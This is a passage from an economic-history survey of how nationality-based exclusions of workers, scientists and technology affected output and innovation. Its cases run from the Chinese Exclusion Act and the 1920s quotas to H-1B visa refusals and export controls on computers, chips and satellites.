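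Later laws are another possible reason. Hoi found that US-born workers filled most of the vacant jobs at first and that immigrants from other countries largely replaced the Chinese in the long run. Long and colleagues report that the Japanese population of the eight states grew from 158 in 1880 to more than 24,000 by 1900. But a 1907 agreement with Japan all but ended Japanese immigration too, and the laws of 1917 and the 1920s excluded most other Asians. A study that ends in 1900 would include employers finding substitutes but miss the later restrictions that cut off some of them, which a study that runs to 1940 would cover. Similarly, a chip ban could do little harm for years, then more once the government extends it to rented chips or a second supplier.

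Hoi found no sign that employers in the affected areas replaced Chinese workers with equipment, probably because most of their industries had no equipment in the 1880s that could do the work.

### Paper sons and border crossers

The Act also created one of the first large markets for evading a nationality rule. Chinese immigrants got around it by deceiving officials at the port or avoiding them.

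The deception relied on the exemptions. Merchants could still enter with their minor children, and so could US citizens of Chinese descent. In 1898 the Supreme Court confirmed that children born in the United States to Chinese parents were citizens. A labourer could therefore buy the identity of a merchant's or citizen's son and become what the Chinese community called a "paper son". The San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906 made this easier by destroying the city's birth records, so a man already in the country could claim US birth and later report sons in China, real or invented. Officials responded by questioning migrants at length about their families and villages. Migrants studied "coaching papers" on the boat to prepare, and sometimes real sons had to study them too.

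Other labourers crossed from Canada or Mexico. *Through the Back Door* (Ryo, 2006) describes boats on Puget Sound that carried opium as well as people, and crossings by the Niagara and St. Lawrence rivers. From Mexico, smugglers used freight cars under customs seals, which immigration officers had no authority to break. When the government tightened enforcement on the railways, people took rowboats across the Rio Grande or walked over mountain trails. There were few American inspectors. In 1897 the San Francisco office that enforced the exclusion laws had a staff of seven, including an interpreter and a clerk.

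Canada and Mexico admitted Chinese labourers under much looser rules, so the routes ran through them. Deportation didn't work well either. Until 1892 the law sent people back to the country they had come from, which could mean Canada, and they could try again. From 1885 Canada also charged Chinese immigrants an entry tax, which American marshals weren't allowed to pay, so they couldn't return a migrant who didn't have the money. In 1892 Congress ordered deportation to China, but some migrants were glad of a free trip home, and courts continued to disagree about where to send people.

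Estimates of how many people got in illegally differ enormously:

| Estimate | What it counts | Rough number per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least 17,300 | Border crossings, 1882–1920 | 450 |
| 7,000 to 21,000 | People smuggled in, 1910–1920 | 700 to 2,100 |
| 20,000 a year | People smuggled in, according to a 1901 congressional report | 20,000 |
| At least 25 percent of more than 300,000 | Recorded arrivals who had no right to enter, 1882–1943 | 1,200 |

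The congressional figure is hard to believe. At that rate, within five years smugglers would have brought in as many people as the whole Chinese population of 1880, yet the census shows that population shrinking. The estimates of border crossings leave out paper sons, who came through official ports and were recorded as arrivals. The share of recorded arrivals who were fraudulent is also very uncertain, but inspectors at the Angel Island station in San Francisco Bay thought it was as high as 90 percent. After 1957, when the government offered legal status to those who confessed, more than 11,000 people admitted to having come as paper sons and implicated about 19,000 others. Ryo warns that these official statistics may be unreliable, and another source gives only 8,000 confessions.

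The Act was largely effective despite this evasion. Hoi notes that more than 40,000 Chinese people entered in the year before it took effect, though some may have been hurrying to arrive before it did. The lowest estimate of later border crossings is about 1 percent of that number a year. Even if three-quarters or more of the fraud went undetected, illegal entry did not keep the Chinese population from falling. The 64 percent drop in Chinese workers already reflects evasion, because census takers counted residents whether or not they had entered legally, except any who hid.

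Ryo doubts that wages and the risk of arrest fully explain why people broke the law. Many Chinese people considered it unjust. In 1892 Congress required Chinese labourers to register for residence certificates, but by May 1893 only about 13,000 had done so, while more than 90,000 had not. Her evidence is mostly indirect, since few border crossers left a record of their views. But if she is right, estimates of smuggling based only on profit and punishment will be too low when the people a rule targets think it illegitimate.

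### The quotas of the 1920s

Laws passed in 1921 and 1924 gave each nationality an annual quota based on how many of its people had lived in the United States at an earlier census. More than 222,000 Italians arrived in 1921, but the first law allowed about 40,000 a year and the second fewer than 4,000. The Scandinavian countries received a combined quota of more than 41,000 under the first law, although only 23,000 Scandinavians had come. Because Italians and Scandinavians had settled in different places, some American counties lost most of their supply of new workers while others lost little.

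Employers in the cities hired other workers, and farmers bought machines. According to Hoi's summary of the research, Abramitzky and colleagues found that US-born workers and immigrants from unrestricted countries largely replaced the excluded workers. They also found that the quotas sped up the mechanisation of agriculture, a result two other research teams also reported. *Immigration Restrictions and Natives’ Intergenerational Mobility* (Feigenbaum, Hung and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people moved to the affected counties from elsewhere in the United States and from Canada and Mexico, which had no quotas. But the newcomers went mainly to urban areas and didn't fully replace the people who had been kept out.

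The quotas hurt the sons of US-born white men. Feigenbaum and colleagues linked boys in earlier censuses to their adult lives in 1940 and compared counties by their exposure to the quotas. Moving from a county with low exposure to one with high exposure, a gap of 5 percentage points, reduced a white son's chance of reaching a higher-status occupation than his father by 1.9 percentage points and his weekly wage by 2.6 percent. For Black men, who had competed more directly with the excluded Europeans for low-skilled city jobs, the estimates were mostly positive but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

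White workers seem to have lost out because the immigrants' work had complemented theirs. The harm to white sons' mobility was almost twice as large in counties that relied more on immigrants who didn't speak English and so were less likely to do the same work as Americans. White men from exposed counties also spent about 0.16 fewer years in school. According to Feigenbaum and colleagues, the lost schooling accounts for at most 22 to 49 percent of the fall in weekly wages.

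The quotas also reduced local invention. Doran and Yoon's earlier draft found fewer patents in the cities that lost the most immigrants. The expanded study, *Labor and Invention as Complements* (Davison, Doran and Yoon, 2025), compares 2,804 counties and finds that patenting in the half more exposed to the quotas fell by 15 percent of its average level. The study divides each county's patents by its 1920 population, so some of the fall could reflect fewer residents in later years. It avoids this problem in a second comparison, which finds that people who had already patented something before 1921 applied for 11 percent fewer patents if they lived in an exposed county.

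Davison and colleagues also found that patenting fell most in firms with large factories, as one would expect if these firms' inventions had depended on having many workers to use them. But they measured factory size in 1929, when the quotas had been in force for years and might already have changed it. The inventors in the sample may also be unusual, because the method could match only people whose names were unique in the census.

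So mechanisation on farms sped up while patenting in exposed counties fell. There is no contradiction in this, since a farmer who buys a tractor is using something that already exists. The quotas gave him a reason to buy it, but that doesn't mean they gave anyone a reason to invent a better one. (The quotas also kept out scientists, whose effect on invention worked differently.)

### Mexican farm workers after 1964

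From 1942 the United States let employers hire Mexican labourers, or *braceros*, on temporary contracts. In the programme's later years almost half a million came every year for the harvests, usually for six weeks to six months. The Kennedy administration began to discourage their use in 1962 by sharply raising the wage farmers had to pay them, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. The purpose was to raise wages and employment for American farm workers.

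Officials soon announced that the exclusion had worked. Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, pointed out that farm wages had risen across the country in 1965 and that more Americans were doing seasonal farm work in California, Michigan and Texas. A Senate report likewise cited wage increases in California, Arizona and Texas. But Clemens and colleagues point out that the same report recorded similar increases in dozens of states that the exclusion hadn't affected. Neither Wirtz nor the Senate had compared the affected states with the unaffected ones.

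Clemens and colleagues made that comparison using archival records of where the braceros had worked, which earlier researchers had lacked. They sorted the states by how much labour each had lost. The most exposed states lost about a third of their hired seasonal workers, yet farm wages and the employment of domestic farm workers changed in much the same way there as in states that had employed no braceros.

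The data were precise enough to rule out the wage increase expected if farmers had kept the same methods and crops, so the finding of "no detectable effect" was not simply a result of noisy data. Farmers instead adopted techniques that needed less labour where they could, and otherwise shifted towards crops that needed fewer workers.

Farmers can adapt to a shortage of workers without raising wages by changing crops, which economists call a Rybczynski adjustment. In an invented example, a region has 28 fields and 100 workers. A field of vegetables takes ten workers and a field of grain takes one, so eight fields of vegetables and 20 of grain keep everyone busy. If 27 workers leave, the region can keep all its land in use with five fields of vegetables and 23 of grain. Each field has as many workers as its crop needed before, so as long as crop prices don't change, an extra worker is worth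 no more to a farmer than before. However, the region now grows almost 40 percent fewer vegetables.

Evasion seems to have mattered little in the years just after 1964, when neither Americans nor unauthorised Mexican workers nor other foreigners replaced the braceros to any great extent. This is perhaps partly because farmers who had bought a machine or stopped growing a crop had less need to hire anyone illegally. In 1882, by contrast, employers had few machines they could use instead, and the demand for Chinese workers remained.

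The size of the initial loss doesn't explain why the 1882 Act apparently did so much more damage. Chinese men made up 21 percent of the workers in the exposed western counties, so losing 64 percent of them removed about 13 percent of the workforce. The most exposed farming states lost a third of their hired seasonal labour in 1964, though the two shares aren't strictly comparable because hired seasonal workers are only part of a state's farm labour. Employers' alternatives differed more. Farmers in the 1960s had machines for some crops and could plant others, and city employers in the 1920s could hire from Canada, Mexico and the rest of the United States. Western employers in the 1880s had to attract workers from thousands of miles away, and they lost some of their alternatives when later laws excluded other Asians.

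The comparison can't prove that substitutes explain the different outcomes, because the two studies measured different things. The study of the 1882 Act measured manufacturing output over almost six decades as well as effects on workers. The bracero study measured farm workers' wages and employment, and some farmers may have had substantial losses in 1965 without changing what they paid their workers. But the pattern also holds within single episodes. Under the 1882 Act, white miners who already lived in the West took over jobs that Chinese workers had held, while workers who would have had to come from the East mostly stayed there. In the 1920s, replacement migrants went to the cities much more than to the countryside.

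## Scientists and engineers excluded by nationality

Excluding scientists can harm people whom the rule never mentions, because a laboratory that loses a physicist also loses what the physicist would have taught colleagues. Economists have measured this harm for the American quotas of the 1920s, which kept out scientists as well as labourers, and for the break between Allied and German scientists after 1914. They have also measured how companies respond when the US government refuses visas to engineers they want to hire.

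### Scientists who stayed away despite an exemption

Congress aimed the quota laws of 1921 and 1924 at unskilled labourers from southern and eastern Europe and exempted academics and students. Under the 1924 law, a professor with at least two years in the profession could enter outside the quota, as could anyone aged 15 or over who came only to study, but scientists in industry had no exemption.

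Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, tested whether the exemptions worked. Their main source was the 1956 edition of *American Men of Science*, a directory that gives the birthplaces and careers of 82,094 scientists, including women, in the United States and Canada. Before the 1924 law, 489 of these scientists had come to the United States from southern and eastern Europe and 557 from northern and western Europe. After the law, another 2,842 came from northern and western Europe. If the ratio between the two regions had stayed the same, 2,495 would have come from southern and eastern Europe (2,842 × 489/557). Only 1,331 did, 1,164 fewer.

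Most of the missing scientists were students or professors, whom the law allowed in. The same calculation gives 670 missing students and 122 missing professors, compared with 402 missing industry scientists. The figure for professors is very uncertain because the directory lists only seven who arrived before 1924, five from southern and eastern Europe and two from the north and west. A third professor from the north and west would have cut the estimate from 122 to 69. The student figure is less uncertain because it is based on about 300 earlier students from each region.

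All of these numbers depend on the assumption that scientists would have kept arriving from the two regions in the same proportion. That is a strong assumption for this period, because many scientists fled Nazi Germany, which raised arrivals from the north and west. But scientists in Poland and Hungary soon had at least as much reason to leave.

Moser and colleagues suggest that exempt people stayed away because the laws had declared their nationalities unwanted. The student exemption also covered only people who came to study, so it may have been worth little to someone who hoped to work in America after graduating. Either way, the quotas reduced arrivals even among people they didn't cover. But of the 121 scientists from southern and eastern Europe already listed in the directory's 1921 edition, 95 percent stayed in the United States for the rest of their lives.

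### The patents their colleagues didn't file

To measure the effect on invention, Moser and colleagues used keywords from scientific publications to sort physical scientists into 646 research fields. They counted a field as exposed if researchers based in southern or eastern Europe had published in it before the 1924 law, and 332 fields met this definition. In combinatorics, for example, they found 162 researchers in that region and 22 in the United States.

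US scientists' patent filings in the exposed fields grew fivefold, from 165 a year before the law to 847 a year in the three decades after it. In the other fields, their filings grew more than ninefold, from 188 a year to 1,784. The estimated shortfall in the exposed fields was 29 percent, based on a difference-in-differences comparison that gives every field equal weight. It was 51 percent in fields where southern and eastern Europe had at least as many researchers as America. The gap opened slowly, becoming statistically significant only in 1930–32 and reaching its largest size, 38 percent, in 1948–50.

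Most fields had no patents in most years, so Moser and colleagues added a small number to every count before taking logarithms. The same practice makes some estimates for the Chinese Exclusion Act hard to trust, but their result held when they changed the number or used methods that don't need one.

The exposed fields might also have been running out of ideas, in which case scientists in other countries should have patented less in them too. Canada passed no such quotas, and Canadian scientists' patenting in the exposed fields did not fall significantly relative to other fields. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it is limited because Canadian scientists had filed hardly any patents in either group of fields before 1924. A shortage of ideas could have shown up only as slower growth afterwards.

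A thousand or so absent scientists seems too few to explain such a large loss. Moser and colleagues therefore asked who would have filed the missing patents. They began by splitting the loss into two parts:

missing patents = (missing scientists × average patents per scientist) + (lost patents per scientist × average number of scientists)

Each average is the midpoint between what happened and what they would have expected if the exposed fields had kept pace with the others.

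| Exposed fields after the 1924 law | Actual | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work by scientists | 422,303 | 477,836 |
| Patents per scientist per year | 0.060 | 0.099 |
| Patents | 25,408 | 47,082 |

The exposed fields had 12 percent fewer scientists than expected and 39 percent fewer patents per scientist. The shortage of scientists accounts for about 4,400 of the 21,674 missing patents, or 20 percent, and lower output per scientist accounts for the rest.

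Moser and colleagues then divided the missing patents by the scientists' birthplace. US-born scientists account for 81 percent, scientists from southern and eastern Europe for only 6 percent, and immigrants from other regions for 12 percent. The 6 percent is a net figure. The absence of southern and eastern European scientists accounted for 11 percent, but those who were admitted filed more patents than expected, which offset about 5 percent.

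This calculation attributes the whole shortfall to the quotas. If something else also held back the exposed fields, the quotas caused a smaller loss, and the absent scientists accounted for a larger share of it. Moser and colleagues calculated that the 568 physical scientists who never came would have filed about 2,000 patents. That is 9 percent of the 21,674 missing patents, but 19 percent of the roughly 10,500 implied by the more cautious 29 percent estimate. Even on that estimate, most of the missing patents would have come from people who were free to work in America.

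### Lost collaborators

US-born scientists may have invented less because they had fewer people to learn from. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian-born mathematician famous for the number of his co-authors, shows how this can happen. The United States refused him a re-entry visa in 1954 and didn't let him back until 1963. The share of his new co-authors who were US scientists fell from 60 percent before 1954 to 24 percent during the years he was excluded.

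Patents show a similar pattern. Moser and colleagues looked at US-born scientists who had patented with someone from southern or eastern Europe, or with one of that person's co-inventors. After the quotas, this group filed 26 percent fewer patents than expected from the record of scientists with similar ties to northern and western Europeans. Firms that had employed scientists from southern and eastern Europe also seem to have suffered, though there were only eight of them, too few to prove much. Their yearly patents roughly doubled after the quotas, while those of 18 firms that had employed northern and western Europeans almost tripled.

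The quotas could also have helped some American scientists by reducing competition for university posts and laboratory space. If so, the benefit was smaller than the harm. Scientists who had worked or studied in the United States before 1924 filed 10 percent fewer patents if they were in an exposed field. Their patenting fell less than that of the exposed fields as a whole, so much of the damage probably came through scientists who started later. Moser and colleagues conclude that the Americans who took the immigrants' places were less productive than the immigrants would have been.

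Some of the excluded scientists went to Palestine. According to a 1955 register of notable Jews, an average of 1.4 scientists a year moved there from southern and eastern Europe in the 1910s, and 8.8 a year between 1920 and 1925. In 1925, fifteen went to Palestine and one to the United States. The Italian physicist Giulio Racah moved to Palestine in 1939, after the Fascist government barred Jews from higher education, and established theoretical physics in what became Israel.

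However, the increase began before the 1924 law, and after 1925 the average was only 2.3 a year, which adds up to fewer than 60 people by 1950. Even allowing for gaps in the register, Palestine can't have received more than a small part of the 1,164. Moser and colleagues think few of the others found refuge elsewhere. Many presumably remained in places that Germany later occupied.

### Allied and German science after 1914

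The First World War cut scientists off from each other's work without making many of them move. Before the war, German scientists had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and researchers elsewhere read their journals and met them at conferences. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 science laureates, signed a manifesto supporting Germany's military actions in Belgium. Allied scientists responded with a boycott and founded the International Research Council, which shut scientists from Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria out of Allied associations and most international meetings. In 1922 the Allied majority rejected a proposal from neutral countries to invite the excluded scientists back, and the boycott did not formally end until June 1926.

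Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used arrival stamps in Harvard's library to measure how quickly foreign journals reached America. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the First World War, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days after the war, between 1921 and 1923. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and never more than about four weeks in the years they checked.

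Iaria and colleagues then examined the references in 35,126 papers from leading journals between 1905 and 1930. For each paper, they calculated what share of its references to research from the previous five years went to the author's own country, to countries on the same side in the war and to countries on the enemy side. After 1914 the enemy share fell by 22 percentage points relative to the home share, a drop equal to 85 percent of the prewar enemy share.

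The 85 percent estimate combines the fall in the enemy's share with the rise in the home share, so it is larger than the fall in the enemy's share alone. The corresponding figure for the most-cited 1 percent of research is 131 percent, and a share can't fall by more than 100 percent. Since the three shares add up to about 100 percent, we can work out the actual fall in the enemy's share from the estimates. Enemy research roughly halved, from about 25 percent of recent references to about 13 percent.

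Scientists on each side most likely cited less of the enemy's recent research because they didn't know about it. If they had known about it and refused to cite it, they should also have stopped citing enemy research from before the war, and they didn't. Papers by scientists in neutral countries showed no comparable fall in citations of foreign work.

### The most important research

To see whether the loss of knowledge reduced output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 and compared fields by how much each had relied on enemy research before the war. Of the most-cited research that US biochemists referred to, 32 percent came from what became the enemy side, mainly Germany, compared with 6 percent for US biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists each published 0.15 fewer papers a year, or about a third less, than if they had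 fared like the biologists. That figure comes from a relationship fitted across many countries and fields, not from a direct count of the two groups' papers. For Italian physicists, who relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, the implied loss was 55 percent compared with a field that had used only its own country's best work.

Output fell most when scientists lost access to the very best research. Iaria and colleagues ranked research by the citations it has received to date, then repeated the comparison for the top 1, 3 and 5 percent. For each percentage point of a field's references that had gone to the enemy's top 1 percent, output fell more than twice as much as for its top 3 percent, and more than four times as much as for its top 5 percent. The wider categories include a few essential results and many that scientists could replace or ignore.

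The essential part of enemy research seems to have been small. In the average paper, 1.3 percent of recent references were to enemy research in the top 1 percent, and 2.9 percent were to enemy research in the top 3 percent. Multiplying each share by the estimated loss per percentage point gives almost the same total. This rough calculation suggests that the additional papers in the top 3 percent added almost nothing to the damage, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

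Scientists who depended on enemy research also made fewer major discoveries. In a field like US biochemistry, the estimated fall in their chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination was as large as the entire prewar chance. They introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half, but the less productive half lost a larger share of their earlier output.

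### War or boycott

Iaria and colleagues tried to separate the loss of knowledge from the other ways war disrupts science. They compared scientists in the same field, on the same side and in the same year, such as chemists in different Allied countries. They allowed for combat and deaths in each country, and used more than 6,500 obituaries to check that scientists who had relied on foreign research weren't dying in greater numbers. They also left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas. The main result changed little, and it also appeared within the United States, where no fighting took place.

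The comparison between friendly and enemy countries is less convincing. Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries seem to have lost about half as much as those who had relied on the enemy's. But when Iaria and colleagues used the top 1 percent of research, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Wartime trouble with mail and travel to any foreign country could therefore explain more of the loss than the split between the two sides does.

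It is harder still to say how much of the damage was due to the boycott. The enemy's share of references, again relative to the home share, was 22 points below its earlier level during the war, 25 points below during the boycott and 19 points below afterwards. Peace alone clearly didn't restore contact, but a paper from 1919 would have cited research from 1915 to 1919, so some of the fall in the boycott years reflects what scientists had missed during the war. The main estimates for publications cover the whole period after 1914, and the yearly ones show no recovery by 1930 among the scientists who had relied on enemy research. The biochemists' loss of about a third is therefore the combined effect of war and boycott, and we don't know how much damage a boycott in peacetime would have done.

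### Visa refusals and jobs abroad

Companies that can't bring an engineer into the country can sometimes hire one elsewhere. The H-1B visa lets a US employer hire a foreign worker, usually with at least a bachelor's degree, for three years with one renewal. An annual cap limits new visas for businesses but not for universities. The cap excludes people because they lack American citizenship or residence, whatever their nationality, though citizens of a few countries with trade agreements are exempt. The cap fell in 2004, and in years of high demand the government allocated visas by lottery.

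*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2019) matches visa records with confidential data on US multinational companies. Employers must file a preliminary application for each worker, and only cost limits how many they can file, so Glennon could compare the number of workers each company wanted with the number of visas it received. The visa lotteries provide especially good evidence because chance decided which companies fell short, so a company already planning to expand abroad had the same odds as any other.

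Glennon found that, overall, companies that received fewer visas hired more people at their existing foreign offices and opened offices in new countries. The growth was mainly in Canada, India and China, and the effect was largest at companies that depended heavily on H-1B workers and did a lot of research. Visa refusals could instead have reduced expansion abroad, because immigrant employees can help a company set up an office in their home country.

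In a later version of the paper, Glennon (2020) estimated that the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for each visa refusal, and the most international companies hired 0.9. NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) reports her finding that, after 2004, companies that depended on skilled foreign workers increased their foreign employment 27 percent more than companies that depended on them less.

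These figures count jobs, so the person hired in Canada may not be the one who was refused a visa. They also don't cover the other 60 jobs at the average company, which may have gone to Americans or never been created. The cap could have helped some American workers even though it sent other jobs abroad.

Companies without foreign offices have fewer options, even if they lose just as much from a refusal. A start-up with ten employees probably couldn't open a research centre abroad, as Microsoft did in Vancouver in 2007. Glennon told the Senate Budget Committee that start-ups are more likely to fail when they cannot hire immigrants, and that restrictive immigration laws send jobs and innovation to other countries.

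In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B petitions. In 2017 the filing fee ranged from $1,710 to $6,460, depending on the size of the company. The new fee may not have the same effect as the refusals that Glennon studied, because a lottery refuses visas regardless of how valuable the worker is, while a fee mainly deters companies from hiring workers who are worth less to them than the fee. Companies that can hire abroad can also avoid the fee by doing so.

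### Excluding people and withholding knowledge

A country that refuses a foreign engineer may strengthen another country's laboratories. In the H-1B case, some of the additional jobs went to China, whose technology the US government was trying to slow by other means. Other countries' gain depends on whether the excluded people can find work there. Offices in Canada and India were ready to take them or others with similar skills, but many of the European scientists whom the quotas kept out had nowhere to go.

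A boycott of knowledge leaves scientists where they are, but each side loses what it would have learned from the other, so its loss depends on how much it relied on the other's best work. If one country takes 30 percent of its most important references from a rival and the rival takes 10 percent in return, a complete break should do about three times as much damage to the first country, even if the first country imposed it. Allied scientists were vulnerable to such a break because Germany led in several of their fields. The drop in citations was somewhat larger on the Allied side than on the German side. But Iaria and colleagues combined the two sides when they estimated lost publications, so we can't tell which side's output suffered more.

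Excluding people also interrupts learning, which is why US-born scientists lost so much under the quotas. But the harm appears more slowly than when scientists lose access to foreign research. A country that stops admitting scientists still has those who came earlier, just as a laboratory under a chip ban keeps its old chips, and the quotas had no clear effect on patents until about 1930. After 1914, scientists who had depended on research from enemy countries began to fall behind almost immediately, because they needed the new work published there each year.

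## Goods and technology withheld from rival countries

A country that loses access to a foreign product can sometimes learn to make it. Results varied widely across five well-known cases, from cotton yarn in the Napoleonic Wars to chipmaking chemicals in 2019. For each case, we ask how hard the product was to make, how much of it still got past the restrictions, how long it took to develop a substitute, and how good and expensive the substitute was.

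### Cotton yarn under Napoleon

In 1806 Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods. He wanted to weaken Britain by taking away its customers, so France imposed the restriction on its own buyers. For French cotton spinners, the effect was much like a foreign embargo, because it kept out better and cheaper British yarn.

France had about 900 spinning jennies in 1790, when Britain had about 18,000, and just before the Napoleonic blockade French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much as British yarn, according to *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015). Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, but the French had obtained blueprints and had hired British engineers, including twelve for a single mill in Toulouse. An early jenny was also cheap, at about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and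 most French machines were probably still worked by hand.

Smugglers kept bringing in British yarn, but by longer routes. Juhász traced these routes using the ship movements in Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper. In the north, goods went through Gothenburg and the island of Helgoland, and in the south through Gibraltar and Malta. British exports to northern Europe fell to about a third of their peak, while those to the Mediterranean quadrupled. Juhász converted every route into the equivalent distance over land, counting a kilometre at sea as 0.15 kilometres on land. By this measure, the average distance from London to a French department (an administrative district) rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. The increase was largest in the north, where yarn had previously come straight across the Channel.

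Because the protection differed by region, Juhász could use difference-in-differences to compare 88 departments in 1803 and 1812. She ranked them by how much their distance from London had grown. A department at the 75th percentile was predicted to add more spindles than one at the 25th, by about as many as the average department had in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which had less trade with Britain and no new technology, showed no such pattern. Across the French Empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million in nine years.

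The regional comparison doesn't show how much of that total increase the blockade caused. Some modern firms near the Spanish border went bankrupt, and some southern officials blamed foreign yarn, which now entered through the south. If the diverted yarn hurt southern spinners, the gap between north and south was larger than the gain to France as a whole.

The northern advantage lasted. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887, though the statistical link behind these figures is fairly weak. In the published version, Juhász (2018) reports that the protected regions also had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

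French yarn remained inferior for decades. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that in the late 1850s a French spinning worker produced about 40 percent as much as a British one. French prices were about 25 percent higher, even though wages were more than a third lower. France couldn't sell its cotton goods in Britain, though it exported them elsewhere. It banned British textiles until 1860, and Pseudoerasmus argues that this long protection may have kept the industry backward.

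France built a large cotton industry in less than ten years, but the industry was still uncompetitive half a century later. It probably grew so quickly because the machines were cheap. Under the investment condition given earlier, a spinner who could recover the price of a machine within a few years didn't need to expect a long blockade to justify buying one.

### Computers for the Soviet Union

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members restricted computer exports especially tightly. Soviet engineers could design good computers, and their BESM-6 came close to the best Western machines, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). But Soviet industry struggled to make advanced computers in large numbers.

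In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to import and copy foreign computers instead of developing its own. Its engineers mainly copied IBM's System/360, which was designed for mass production and had been on the market since 1964. TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing* recounts that they began in 1968, with plans and parts obtained secretly from the West, and released their version in 1972, eight years after IBM's. The planners hoped to have 35,000 of these computers running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980.

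Copying spared the engineers many mistakes, but they couldn't start until IBM had finished. If each copy takes several years, the copier falls that much further behind with every new generation. Some time after 1975, Time magazine reported that the most advanced computers in general use in the Soviet Union were still close copies of IBM's 1964 series.

Many Western computers reached the East despite export controls, some of them legally. According to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States let Britain sell its slower computers there to keep Britain in CoCom. In 1975 the Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac machines for about $5 million each. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* also describes the smuggling of semiconductors and powerful computers that helped Soviet missile and aircraft designers.

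The Soviet Union didn't use its imports well. A truck factory, a military plant, the state tourist agency and the Olympic Committee might all try to get the same IBM computer, and Soviet organisations often outbid each other. Soviet ministries also asked several intelligence agencies to obtain identical machines. A count of smuggled computers would therefore overstate how much the smuggling helped.

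Galeev and Sastry judge that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", even though it was poorly enforced. It is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused, because central planning also held the industry back and there was no similar country without an embargo to compare with the Soviet Union.

In *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis in history, Cappiello (2010) argues that the controls widened the technology gap between East and West, and that loosening them in the 1960s also helped widen it. The 1967 decision came within months of a change in US policy that allowed licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. Once Soviet planners thought they could buy Western technology, they diverted money from their own designers. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said "we chose the wrong one" of the two possible paths.

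Cappiello's evidence for the connection is mainly that one decision came soon after the other. She also accepts that Western computers were already far superior by 1967, so the Soviet Union might have fallen behind even if it had kept its own designs. But if she is right, partial access to foreign technology can also hold a rival back, because it gives the rival less reason to fund its own research.

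### Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied, and the department refused, as the company confirmed to The Register (2015) the following April. US agencies believed that the computers were involved in "nuclear explosive activities", according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*. The refusal stopped an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* says that the upgrade would have doubled its size in 2015, to a theoretical peak of 110 petaflops. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.)

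Fourteen months after Intel's confirmation, China had a faster machine without any American processors. The Christian Science Monitor's *How China built world's fastest computer without US chips* (2016) reports that Sunway TaihuLight ran at 93 petaflops, more than twice the speed of Tianhe-2. That measured speed isn't directly comparable with the upgrade's theoretical 110 petaflops, but TaihuLight would still have been faster if the upgrade had doubled Tianhe-2's measured speed.

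Most of TaihuLight's development probably came before the refusal, though the refusal may have sped up the work or brought it more money. The fourteen months after the refusal were very little time to design a new processor, manufacture it and build the world's largest computer around it. Even if the engineers had started in August 2014, they would have had less than two years. Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales* reported at the time of the refusal that Chinese-designed chips already ran several supercomputers, including an earlier Sunway machine.

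TaihuLight stood at a different centre, in Wuxi, so it didn't replace the missing Intel parts, and the operators of Tianhe-2 still had to find other processors for their upgrade. The case is therefore better evidence of what Chinese engineers could already do in 2015 than of how quickly they could respond to a ban.

Supercomputer processors are easier to replace than most chips in one respect, because the state pays for them. The Wuxi centre didn't need its processors to beat Intel's on price, and it needed only enough for one computer. Intel may have lost less than the size of Tianhe-2 suggests, since TOP500 reports that the company had sold the original parts at a discount of nearly 70 percent. In August 2015 China began to require its own export licences for supercomputer parts.

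### Satellites without American parts

In March 1999, amid fears of Chinese espionage, the United States began treating commercial satellites and their parts as munitions. The State Department took over licensing from the Commerce Department and applied the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). US policy also barred Chinese rockets from launching satellites that contained American parts.

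European companies already knew how to build satellites, so they only had to replace the American parts. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, according to CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*. Its successor built one for the Indonesian operator Indosat, with launch planned on a Chinese rocket in 2009, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). The Canadian supplier Com Dev told Via Satellite that it had bought less from the United States because licences took too long.

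Buyers had another reason to avoid American parts, because Chinese launch bids could be as much as 40 percent below Western ones, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. The US policy still hurt China's launch business, which for years had to look for customers among smaller operators in Asia, Africa and South America. By the end of the decade, a large European operator, Eutelsat, had also booked a Chinese launch.

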